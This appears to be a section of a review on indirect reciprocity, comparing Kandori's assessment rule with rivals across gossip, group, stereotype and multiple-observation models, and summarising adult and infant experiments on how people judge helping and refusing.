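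Gossip is the most obvious way to bring opinions together, and Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much of it the rule needs. In their model, each observer judges each donor from one randomly chosen meeting. T rounds of gossip follow. In each round, each person asks a random peer about each member of the population and adopts the peer's opinion. Then everybody observes and judges again.

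Gossip of this kind makes opinions about Bob more uniform. In a population of N people, T rounds of gossip multiply the amount of disagreement by e^(−T/N). Gossip doesn't correct mistakes, though, because a wrong opinion is as likely to spread as a right one. The number of people who consider Bob good therefore stays the same on average.

In another version, everyone can consult a single source, and each person does so with probability Q for each opinion. Two people are then sure to agree if both of them consulted it, which happens with probability Q². The two versions are mathematically equivalent when

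T/N = −ln(1 − Q²).

The next table shows the minimum gossip that makes discriminators stable under Kandori's rule, again with 2% of verdicts wrong and no failed help.

| b/c | Rounds of peer gossip among 100 people | Chance of consulting the single source | Good opinions at this minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 46 | 61% | 76% |
| 2 | 32 | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 20 | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 11 | 33% | 56% |

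A population that just reaches these stability thresholds cooperates only modestly. At b = 5c, people who consult the source a third of the time help in 56% of meetings. For 90% of opinions to be good, they would have to consult it about 73% of the time or go through about 77 rounds of peer gossip.

The effect of peer gossip also depends on T/N, so ten times as many people need ten times as many rounds of gossip. Among 1,000 people with b = 5c, everyone would have to consult roughly 113 peers about each person before the next round of observations. With a single source, a one-third chance of consulting it is enough at any population size. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit the size of groups that can cooperate.

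Observers can replace gossip with perspective-taking, which means judging Ann by Ann's opinion of Bob instead of their own. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that doing this with probability Q² has the same effect as gossip from the single source. Observers would need to take the donor's point of view only about 11% of the time with b = 5c, and about 27% with b = 2c.

Enough gossip makes discriminators stable once they are common, but it doesn't let them spread when they are rare. With b = 5c and T/N = 0.4, a population in the model still ends up as all defectors if it starts with too few discriminators. Without gossip, it ends up as all defectors from any starting point. The original analysis tested discriminators only against unconditional cooperators and defectors. Murase and Hilbe later showed that the same minimum amount of gossip makes discriminators stable against every other action rule.

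### Groups that share their opinions

Gossip often stays inside a family, a profession or a political party. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin divided a population into "gossip groups". Members of a group always agree about everyone's reputation, including outsiders', but different groups judge separately and may use different rules. The model is equivalent to public reputation when there is one group and to private reputation when there are very many.

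They first let two groups compete. Everyone is a discriminator and meets members of both groups, and people tend to switch to the group that earns more. Joining a group means adopting its rule and its current opinions. When the groups are the same size, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(w₁ − w₂) + (b + c)(v₁ − v₂) > 0.

Here w₁ is the share of group 1's members that group 1 considers good, and v₁ is the share that group 2 considers good. The corresponding shares for group 2 are w₂ and v₂. The second part of the formula covers help that isn't returned. When a member of group 2 helps someone in group 1 and gets nothing back, group 1 gains b and group 2 loses c, so the gap between them widens by b + c.

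Suppose group 1 uses Kandori's rule and group 2 uses simple standing, with both kinds of error at 2%. Each group considers 96% of its own members good. The standing group considers 83% of the Kandori group good, but the Kandori group considers 75% of the standing group good. With b = 5 and c = 1, members of the Kandori group earn about a quarter of a unit more per meeting than members of the standing group.

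This lead lets a minority using Kandori's rule take over. A group grows when its share of the population is above a threshold and shrinks when its share is below it. When both groups use the same rule, the threshold is one half, because members of the larger group share their opinions with more of the people they meet. For a group using Kandori's rule, the threshold is below one half against simple standing and image scoring, and usually against shunning. With b = 10, for example, the group can displace shunning from a starting share of about 20%.

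A very small group using Kandori's rule shrinks unless it competes with image scoring, which it can replace from any starting share. Shunning has the advantage at b = 2 because Kandori users give more unreturned help, although defectors could invade as shunning spread. L8 also has the advantage when b is low. The most important limit is that members must share their opinions. When people who switch rules continue to judge separately, Kandori's rule does poorly and simple standing beats the other second-order rules over a range of benefits.

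In Uchida and Sigmund's model of competition within one population, Kandori's rule lost its advantage when the unconditional cooperators disappeared. Kessinger and colleagues attribute the difference to mistaken assessments, which that model left out. These mistakes keep causing disagreements between the groups, so the Kandori group keeps its advantage even when everyone discriminates. This strengthens the case for the rule beyond Uchida and Sigmund's result, but only if newcomers to a group also adopt its opinions.

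The same intolerance of outsiders becomes a problem if the groups are permanent. When two equal groups both use Kandori's rule, each considers 97% of its own members good but only 47% of the other group. With b = 2c, cooperation falls from 93% with one group to 71% with two. Discriminators can resist defectors only if at least 67% of all opinions are good, the same figure as in the gossip table. With three groups, the model's equations predict that about 65% of opinions are good, which is slightly too few. Discriminators who use simple standing persist with any number of groups, but when there are many groups, they coexist with unconditional cooperators.

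Cooperation under Kandori's rule can survive division into more groups if people mostly deal with their own group. When b = 2c, strong insularity can preserve cooperation in a society with as many as five groups. Insularity also tends to spread under the rule, unless dealings with outsiders are especially rewarding, because insular people more often meet those who share their opinions and so receive more help.

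### Looking more than once

All these mechanisms require people to share opinions. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found that observers who never talk can also come to agree if each looks at more than one act. In the simplest version, which they call "look twice, forgive once", Carl watches Ann in two randomly chosen meetings and judges each act by Kandori's rule. He considers her good if he judged at least one of the acts good.

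A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and nobody makes errors, and let r be the share of opinions that are good. Ann's act looks bad to Carl only if they disagree about the recipient, which has probability 2r(1 − r) when opinions are independent. Carl now considers her bad only if this happens twice, so the next share of good opinions is

1 − [2r(1 − r)]².

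If 90% of opinions are good, the share rises to about 97% in the next round of assessment and 99.6% in the one after. If each opinion were based on a single look, the share would instead fall towards one half. Even a population whose opinions have become random recovers, with the share of good opinions rising from 50% to 75%, 86%, 94% and 99% over four rounds.

Defectors benefit much less from the second look. Once almost everyone has a good reputation, nearly all of a defector's refusals look bad, so an observer who looks twice usually sees two bad acts. With b = 5c and both error rates at 2%, discriminators consider each other good more than 99.8% of the time, and by the paper's equations they consider a rare defector good only about 4% of the time.

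A second look helps discriminators only if Carl forgives one bad act. If he requires both acts to be good, discriminators do worse than with a single look, because he is more likely to come across an isolated bad act. Carl forgives a bad act only because he has also seen a good one, whereas the random forgiveness that failed in the models of generosity ignores what else a person has done.

This is a serious answer to the collapse of Kandori's rule under private opinions, since it needs no gossip, institution or shared opinion. It also works over a wide range of benefits if errors aren't too common. When people can choose how many acts to look at, they usually end up choosing the smallest number available above one, even though looking is free. People who look at fewer acts can refuse help slightly more often without being caught, which gives them a small advantage over better-informed people.

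This solution has some weaknesses. A few people who look twice can't take over a population of defectors, because many defectors look good to them after refusing one another. If everyone looks twice and forgives once, people who help at random with a suitable probability can invade, though a mixture of forgiving and strict discriminators can keep them out. Discriminators also have only a tiny advantage over unconditional cooperators. By the paper's equations, with b = 5 and c = 1, a lone unconditional cooperator earns about 0.001 less per meeting than the discriminators, a difference that chance could easily outweigh in a small population.

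Michel-Mata and colleagues also found that looking twice makes discriminators stable under simple standing, shunning and even image scoring. Kandori's rule works when observers look twice, but there is then much less reason to prefer it, because image scoring is easier to apply and works almost as well.

The numerical scores in the 2023 model by Schmid and colleagues also limit the damage from isolated mistakes. But they probably protect Kandori's rule less than they protect milder rules. Once one observer's score for Bob is above the threshold for a good reputation and another's is below it, anything Ann does to him still raises her score with one observer and lowers it with the other.

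### Stereotypes

People sometimes judge strangers by their group. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled such stereotypes. An observer sees one randomly chosen member of a group act, judges that member, usually by Kandori's rule, and applies the judgement to the whole group. Discriminators sometimes use the stereotype and otherwise use individual reputations. Stereotypes and individual reputations can each be public, shared within a group or private.

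Stereotypes can increase cooperation, even though they are a crude guide to any one person. If the whole population shares its stereotypes but people keep their opinions of individuals private, cooperation under Kandori's rule is highest when everyone relies only on stereotypes. If people share their opinions of individuals more widely, cooperation is highest when nobody uses stereotypes. If both kinds of opinion are private, stereotypes make no difference. How widely people share an opinion therefore matters more than how precise it is, which is consistent with the gossip models.

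When people share opinions only within groups, discriminators help their own group more than the other, even though their action rule doesn't require it. This favouritism is stronger under Kandori's rule than under simple standing, shunning or image scoring.

The habit that spreads isn't necessarily the best one for the community. When all opinions are private or shared only within groups, stereotyping can spread until everyone relies on it completely, and it can be hard to eliminate even where it reduces cooperation. In one case with public stereotypes, where looking up an individual's reputation slightly lowers a player's payoff, selection removes stereotyping even though everyone would earn most by always using it.

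Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, studied a different kind of stereotype, in a population with public reputations. A rare newcomer sometimes ignores the recipient's own label and goes by how common good reputations are in the population. Discriminators remain stable under Kandori's rule, and so does a second action rule, which differs only in that a bad donor helps a bad recipient. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and both error rates at 2%, the second rule becomes stable once newcomers stereotype about 4% of the time. The result shows that discriminators can remain stable under Kandori's rule despite some crude judgment. It does not show that stereotypes can repair disagreement, because everyone in this model already agrees about reputations.

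### When cooperation changes the environment

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* adds a shared resource, such as a fishery, to the model of gossip groups. When the resource is plentiful, people play the ordinary donation game. When it is scarce, refusing costs c and helping is free. Cooperation restores the resource and refusal depletes it.

With everyone in one group and b = 3c, Kandori's rule, simple standing and shunning each led to a population of discriminators from every starting point in the example studied. Under image scoring, the population could end up with defectors. The table gives the outcomes when two groups of discriminators with different rules competed, with b = 2c.

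| Competing rules | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Kandori's rule and shunning | Kandori's rule wins from any starting share |
| Kandori's rule and image scoring | Kandori's rule wins from any starting share |
| Kandori's rule and simple standing | either can win, but Kandori's rule wins from more starting points |
| Simple standing and shunning or image scoring | simple standing wins from any starting share |
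| Shunning and image scoring | either can win, with about equal chances |

Shunning can also win if cooperation restores the resource more strongly than in these examples and enough people use shunning at the start.

Part of this success comes from the changing payoffs. Defectors lose their advantage whenever they have depleted the resource, which helps discriminators get started under several rules. The model assumes that members of each group share their opinions, so it extends the result on gossip groups to a new setting but doesn't test whether Kandori's rule could survive without agreement.

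### The price of agreement

In most of these models, gossiping or consulting the source doesn't lower anyone's payoff. Murase and Hilbe note that if it did, that could change what is stable. Kandori's rule gives people a reason to accept some loss, because someone who doesn't know the common opinion of Bob will often treat him in a way that others consider wrong. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on the size of the loss, which would be considerable if people needed more than a hundred conversations about each member of a large population.

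Murase and Hilbe also assume that newcomers differ only in how they act, not in how they judge. They suggest that newcomers whose assessment rule produced more agreement might be able to invade. If so, a rule that needs less gossip could replace the one that needs it most.

The effect of gossip depends on its accuracy as well as its quantity. In a simulation by Gelfand's team, described by Stanford University (2024), agents exchanged gossip with their neighbours, and cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that false gossip can either help or harm cooperation, depending on whether it favours or damages the people it is about and how strong the bias is. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* treats the effect of dishonest gossip as an unsolved problem that needs theory and experiments.

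Under Kandori's rule, a lie that everyone believes may do less harm than one believed by only half of the community. If a rumour convinces everyone that Bob is bad, only Bob suffers, and only until his next turn as donor. If it convinces only half, the harm spreads to the people who deal with him. A single trusted source prevents such splits, but whoever controls it can decide who receives help.

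## Experiments on how people judge helping and refusing

In all of these models, the modeller decides how people judge one another. To test whether real people judge by Kandori's rule or by one of its rivals, experimenters can check whether they think well of someone who refuses to help a bad person and badly of someone who helps one. People who follow Kandori's rule do both, whereas people who follow simple standing, image scoring or shunning do at most one.

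Many experimenters have asked the easier question of whether people pay any attention to the recipient's reputation. People who do aren't pure image scorers, but they may still be far from following Kandori's rule. For example, they may think slightly less of Ann for helping Bob, who is bad, than if she had helped someone good, but still think better of her than of Carl, who refused to help Bob. Under Kandori's rule, they would think better of Carl.

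### Refusing the player who always refuses

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski showed in 2000 that people reward helpers. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski 2016) describes the experiment. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, and a donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. Before deciding, donors saw every "yes" and "no" that the recipient had given earlier. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had better records on average than those who got none. Image scoring and standing both predict this result, so it does not distinguish between them.

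In 2001, Milinski and three colleagues tested whether people follow image scoring or standing. Groups of seven played 16 rounds, and one member of each group, the "NO-player", had secret instructions to refuse everyone. Image scorers and users of standing would both refuse the NO-player, but only image scorers should penalise others for doing so. The experimenters therefore looked at how the group treated people who had refused the NO-player.

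The groups penalised players who had refused the NO-player almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. These players seem to have expected the penalty, because they refused other people less often, as if to repair their records. They would have had no reason to do this if they had expected the others to excuse them. Refusing the NO-player is also justified under Kandori's rule, so the result counts against that rule as much as against standing, but it bears only on the first of the two tests.

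Twelve of the groups could see the recipient's past decisions and also how the people the recipient had helped or refused had themselves behaved. The other eleven saw only the recipient's decisions. The extra information had no obvious effect. Milinski thinks this is probably because everybody had already watched all the earlier rounds, which makes the comparison a weak test of whether such information matters.

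The 2001 paper suggested that people use image scoring, even though it does so badly in theory, because the alternative requires them to remember too much. Judging a refusal can mean going back through a chain of earlier refusals, and forgetting one can leave you unable to decide. An image score is less affected by missing information, because someone with a score of +15 still looks helpful if you missed a few rounds.

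This burden should be heavier under Kandori's rule than under simple standing, because users of simple standing need to know about the recipient only after a refusal.

### Whether people use the recipient's record

Later experiments had more mixed results, which Tateishi and Imada (2026) review in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* before reporting their own. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) gave donors either no information, the recipient's last action, or both that action and the previous action of the person the recipient had helped or refused. Donors helped most when they had both pieces of information. They were more willing to help someone who had helped a good person rather than a bad one, or refused a bad person rather than a good one. Milinski describes these results as similar to his own, while Tateishi and Imada count them as evidence that people use the recipient's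 reputation.

In another experiment that Tateishi and Imada review, donors could help, do nothing or pay to punish. For a small fee, they could also get information about the people the recipient had previously had the chance to help. Among donors who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied only on the recipient's own actions as used both those actions and the information about those people.

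Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, also charged for the information and found that people were willing to pay. According to Tateishi and Imada's summary, participants used it mainly to judge refusals. They were more likely to help someone who had refused a bad person than someone who had refused a good one. This partly supports justified defection, since people treated refusing a bad person as less serious, though they may not have thought well of it.

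In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) let 152 people choose what information to view, free of charge. For each of a recipient's last five rounds, a donor could view what the recipient had done and how often the recipient's partner in that round had helped in the five rounds before it. Donors could view at most four of these ten items. They viewed only the recipient's own actions in a quarter of decisions, and two items of each kind in 38%.

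What donors did next depended on what they saw first:

- If they first saw that the recipient had helped, the reputation of the person helped made no difference to their decision.
- If they first saw that the recipient had refused, they were less likely to help when the person refused had a good record.
- If they first saw that the recipient had dealt with someone good, it mattered a great deal whether the recipient had helped or refused.
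- If they first saw that the recipient had dealt with someone bad, it made no significant difference whether the recipient had helped or refused.

The last result fits poorly with Kandori's rule, under which people who had refused to help a bad person should have received more help than people who had helped one. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Okada and colleagues point out that under the staying rule, people ignore how someone treated a bad person. But the estimate is based on only 254 decisions, so it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

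It is less clear whether people in Swakman's experiment cared whom a donor had helped. Tateishi and Imada report that people didn't, but Okada and colleagues, who found that it made no difference, describe their finding as inconsistent with Swakman's. Neither account suggests that people judged helping a bad person to be worse than refusing to help.

### Ratings of all four cases

A more direct approach is to describe an act and ask people what they think of the donor. Hitoshi Yamamoto, Takahisa Suzuki and Ryohei Umetani did this in three experiments, reported in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*. Each experiment had 200 participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service.

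In the first experiment, participants imagined working in a restaurant where one colleague asks another to take over a night shift. The colleague who asks is either hard-working and always willing to cover for others, or unreliable and disliked. The second experiment described one neighbour asking another for personal advice. The third described an anonymous giving game in which the recipient had donated in either all or none of the last five rounds.

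Each participant judged four cases, in which a donor either helped or refused a recipient who was either good or bad. For each case, they answered three questions about the donor, such as whether they liked him, on five-point scales. The three answers add up to a total between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median totals, derived from the paper's regression estimates.

| Donor's act | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
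|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kandori's rule does poorly on both tests. People approved of donors who helped a bad person almost as much as they approved of those who helped a good one, and they were neutral about donors who refused a bad person. In all three settings, the donor who helped the bad person scored two or three points higher than the donor who refused, but under Kandori's rule the order should be reversed.

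Ratings of the refusal had a single peak in the middle, so the neutral median didn't come from an even split between participants who approved of it and participants who condemned it. Most participants apparently had no strong view. The experiments can't show whether they were unsure or deliberately withholding judgment.

Of the leading eight, L1 fits these ratings best, because it rates all help as good and leaves a donor's reputation unchanged when she refuses to help a bad person. Participants knew nothing about the donor's past, so an unchanged reputation would be neutral. Simple standing and image scoring each match the ratings in three of the four cases, but not the neutral rating for refusing a bad person.

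L1 also predicts that the verdict on refusing a bad person depends on the donor's own past, which the 2020 experiments didn't test. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki tested this prediction in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), using 18 versions of the night-shift story. The donor and the recipient could each have a good reputation, a bad one or none, and each participant read one version. The 1,850 responses fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled good, neutral and bad.

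| Donor's reputation beforehand | After helping a bad person | After refusing a bad person | After refusing a good person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | good | neutral |
| None | good | neutral | bad |
| Bad | neutral | bad | bad |

Helping raised the donor's reputation one step, whoever the recipient was. Refusing lowered it one step, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. Yamamoto and colleagues describe this pattern as L1 extended to three labels.

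The results in the bottom row conflict most with Kandori's rule. Under that rule, a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help another bad person, but participants gave her no credit for refusing. They also thought better of her for helping a bad person, which under the rule would leave her bad.

Participants rated the donor only once, after reading about both her past and her latest act. The steps in the table therefore compare different people's answers to different stories and don't show how any one person's rating changed. Someone who has just read that a donor is lazy may give her a low rating without thinking much about the latest refusal.

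### Some blame for helping the bad

Other experiments show that people hold helping a bad person against the donor to some extent. In a study by Mashima and Takahashi (2008), which Tateishi and Imada summarise, participants considered it more generous to help a bad person than a good one, but also less socially appropriate, and they were less willing to help the donor afterwards. They judged refusing to help a bad person positively. Among the studies of adults, this one comes closest to supporting Kandori's rule, although it too compared donors who helped a bad person with donors who helped a good one, not with donors who refused to help a bad one.

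Tateishi and Imada retested both cases in a preregistered study of 604 Japanese participants. They first divided them into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, a standard way of creating groups that mean almost nothing. Participants then read about 16 donors in a giving game and rated each from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Each donor's recipient had donated in either all or none of the previous five rounds.

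Whether the recipient was good or bad affected people's judgments of refusing about four times as much as their judgments of helping. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one, while donors who helped a bad recipient scored about 4 points lower than donors who helped a good one. People still rated donors who helped a bad recipient as good, and rated donors who refused a bad recipient as roughly neutral.

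The small penalty for helping the bad was about 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group, so it was probably small or absent in the other group. Tateishi and Imada had expected people to pay more attention to the recipient within their own group, partly because this would limit how much they had to keep track of. But group membership made no difference for refusals, which doesn't fit this idea.

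The participants also said whether they would donate to each donor themselves. They were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, the opposite of how they rated those donors. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but they suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who had donated five times out of five because they seemed excessively generous. They recommend repeating the test with real money. Until that is done, the ratings alone are not reliable evidence of whom people would help.

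Mental effort may explain the contrast with the 2001 experiment. Milinski's players had to follow a game, remember it and make their own decisions, while Tateishi and Imada's participants read short descriptions and had to answer questions about them correctly before continuing. People may be able to take the recipient into account when they are given the facts but not in the middle of a game. Tateishi and Imada say that this explanation needs a direct test that varies the mental effort required. Ease can't be the only consideration, because the L1-like pattern in the ratings requires more information than image scoring does.

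### Infants and toddlers

The best-known evidence for a preference like the one Kandori's rule requires comes from babies, mainly from *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others* (Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues, 2011). Santos and colleagues cited this evidence when they argued that the rule is simple enough for people to use.

Each baby watched two puppet shows. In the first, a puppet struggled to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helped lift the lid, and a third jumped on the lid and slammed it shut. In the second show, either the helper or the lid-slammer was playing with a ball and dropped it. One new puppet gave the ball back, and another ran off with it. An experimenter then held up the giver and the taker to see which one the baby would reach for.

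When the helper had dropped the ball, babies of five and eight months both preferred the giver. When the lid-slammer had dropped it, 13 of 16 eight-month-olds chose the taker, according to Live Science's *Even Babies Think Crime Deserves Punishment*, but only 2 of 16 five-month-olds did. Toddlers of 19 months made the same choices as the eight-month-olds.

Hamlin (2014), in *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants*, suspected that the youngest babies had lost track of the events, since the procedure involved five characters and showed each event only once. She repeated the study with babies of about four and a half months, showing them the box scenes repeatedly until their attention dropped. Of these babies, 25 of 28 preferred the giver when the helper had dropped the ball, and 21 of 27 preferred the taker when the lid-slammer had dropped it. Mental load can therefore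 affect whether babies take the target's past into account, much as Milinski suggested for adults.

To test whether babies might just like unpleasant scenes to stay unpleasant, the researchers had the victim of the lid-slamming drop the ball. The older children in the 2011 study preferred the puppet who gave it back. In the 2014 study, 18 of 27 babies did, which is too few to rule out chance but clearly different from the result with the lid-slammer.

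The babies preferred the puppet that treated a bad character badly to the one that treated it well, an order that adults' ratings don't show. But the puppet they preferred stole a ball from the bad character. Stealing is closer to costly punishment than to refusing help, although the thief gains a ball. A baby who prefers a thief to a giver might have no opinion of a puppet that merely stood by.

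A forced choice also shows only which puppet the baby prefers. The baby may like the taker, dislike the giver, or both, and only dislike of the giver would correspond to blaming the giver for helping the bad. A third, neutral puppet could help separate these possibilities.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* describes a related experiment that did include a neutral puppet. The target in that experiment had done nothing wrong and merely had different tastes in food from the baby. Almost all the babies, aged 9 and 14 months, preferred a character who harmed the target to one who helped it. The 14-month-olds also preferred the harmer to the neutral puppet, while the 9-month-olds did not.

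Kandori's rule approves of donors whose decisions match the observer's own opinion of the recipient, and babies who favour those who harm a puppet they dislike are doing something similar. However, the rule supports cooperation only if people are disliked for how they treat others. If babies also dislike puppets for their taste in food, the same preference could lead them to reward cruelty to anyone who is different.

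Toddlers also acted on their preferences. According to Medical Xpress (2011), when 21-month-olds had to give a treat to one of two puppets or take a treat from one, they gave to the good puppet and took from the bad one. Van de Vondervoort, Aknin and colleagues (2018), in *Selectivity in Toddlers’ Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Prosocial and Antisocial Others*, found that 64 toddlers aged 20 months were more likely to give their preferred toys to helpful puppets, although their emotional reactions were less selective. These results concern the action rule. They suggest that toddlers treat good and bad recipients differently, which they would do under any of the assessment rules, but they don't show how toddlers judge others who do the same.

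The reliability of the basic preference for helpers is also uncertain. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to replicate an earlier result with the box show, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had reached for the helper. They found no reliable preference in either attempt, although the first followed the original method as closely as possible.

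ManyBabies 4, a joint replication by 37 laboratories, also found no preference for the helper. It used a different show, in which a character tries to climb a hill and one puppet pushes it up and another pushes it down. The final sample contained 567 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and about 49% of those who saw this show chose the helper.

Neither replication tested whether babies prefer a puppet who harms a wrongdoer. But that preference depends on babies telling the helper from the lid-slammer and remembering which was which. If they often can't do this in a simpler setting, a result of 13 to 3 in a single group of 16 must be repeated in other laboratories before it counts as strong evidence.

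### From judgments to a community's rule

Most of the adult ratings come from Japanese internet users, and Yamamoto and colleagues warn that their results may partly reflect Japanese values. Other experiments that Milinski reviews give some support to the finding that people judge refusing to help a bad person as neutral. In those experiments, people gained a good reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment was deserved.

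The stories in these studies also suit Kandori's rule unusually well. In the night-shift story, everyone at the restaurant, including the participant, dislikes the bad colleague. Kandori's rule needs this kind of shared opinion, yet participants still didn't condemn those who helped him. In models with private opinions, this lenience toward helpers keeps disagreements from spreading, and L1 does much better than Kandori's rule. People may have learned to judge this way because opinions often differ in ordinary life, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

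People in a community may not all judge helping and refusing by the same rule. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) proved that several strategies, reflecting different moral judgments, coexist in every cooperative equilibrium of their model. In their laboratory experiment, more than 75% of participants played one of the strategies predicted by the model. An average rating can't show such a mixture.

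Games seem to partly reflect people's real reputations. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, people who gave to someone in a game were much more likely to have a reputation for generosity with that person, who hadn't seen how they played. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. However, these are recipients' opinions of the people who gave to them, and an assessment rule is about the opinions of third parties.

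The rule people use isn't necessarily the best one for them, so Yamamoto and colleagues built their participants' three-label rule into a model with b = 3 and c = 1. When help failed 2% of the time and new action rules entered at a rate of 2%, most of the population came to refuse only people with bad reputations, and nearly everyone cooperated. When help failed 5% of the time and new action rules entered at a rate of 1%, the population kept helping only people with neutral reputations, and cooperation stayed at about a third. The model leaves out mistaken judgments and has everyone judge by the same rule, so it can't show whether Kandori's rule would have done better.

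An experiment could test the effect of Kandori's rule on cooperation directly by rating people under that rule in some groups and under a rival rule in others, then comparing how much they help. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels came closest to this, but they varied what people knew about each other and let them judge that information as they liked.
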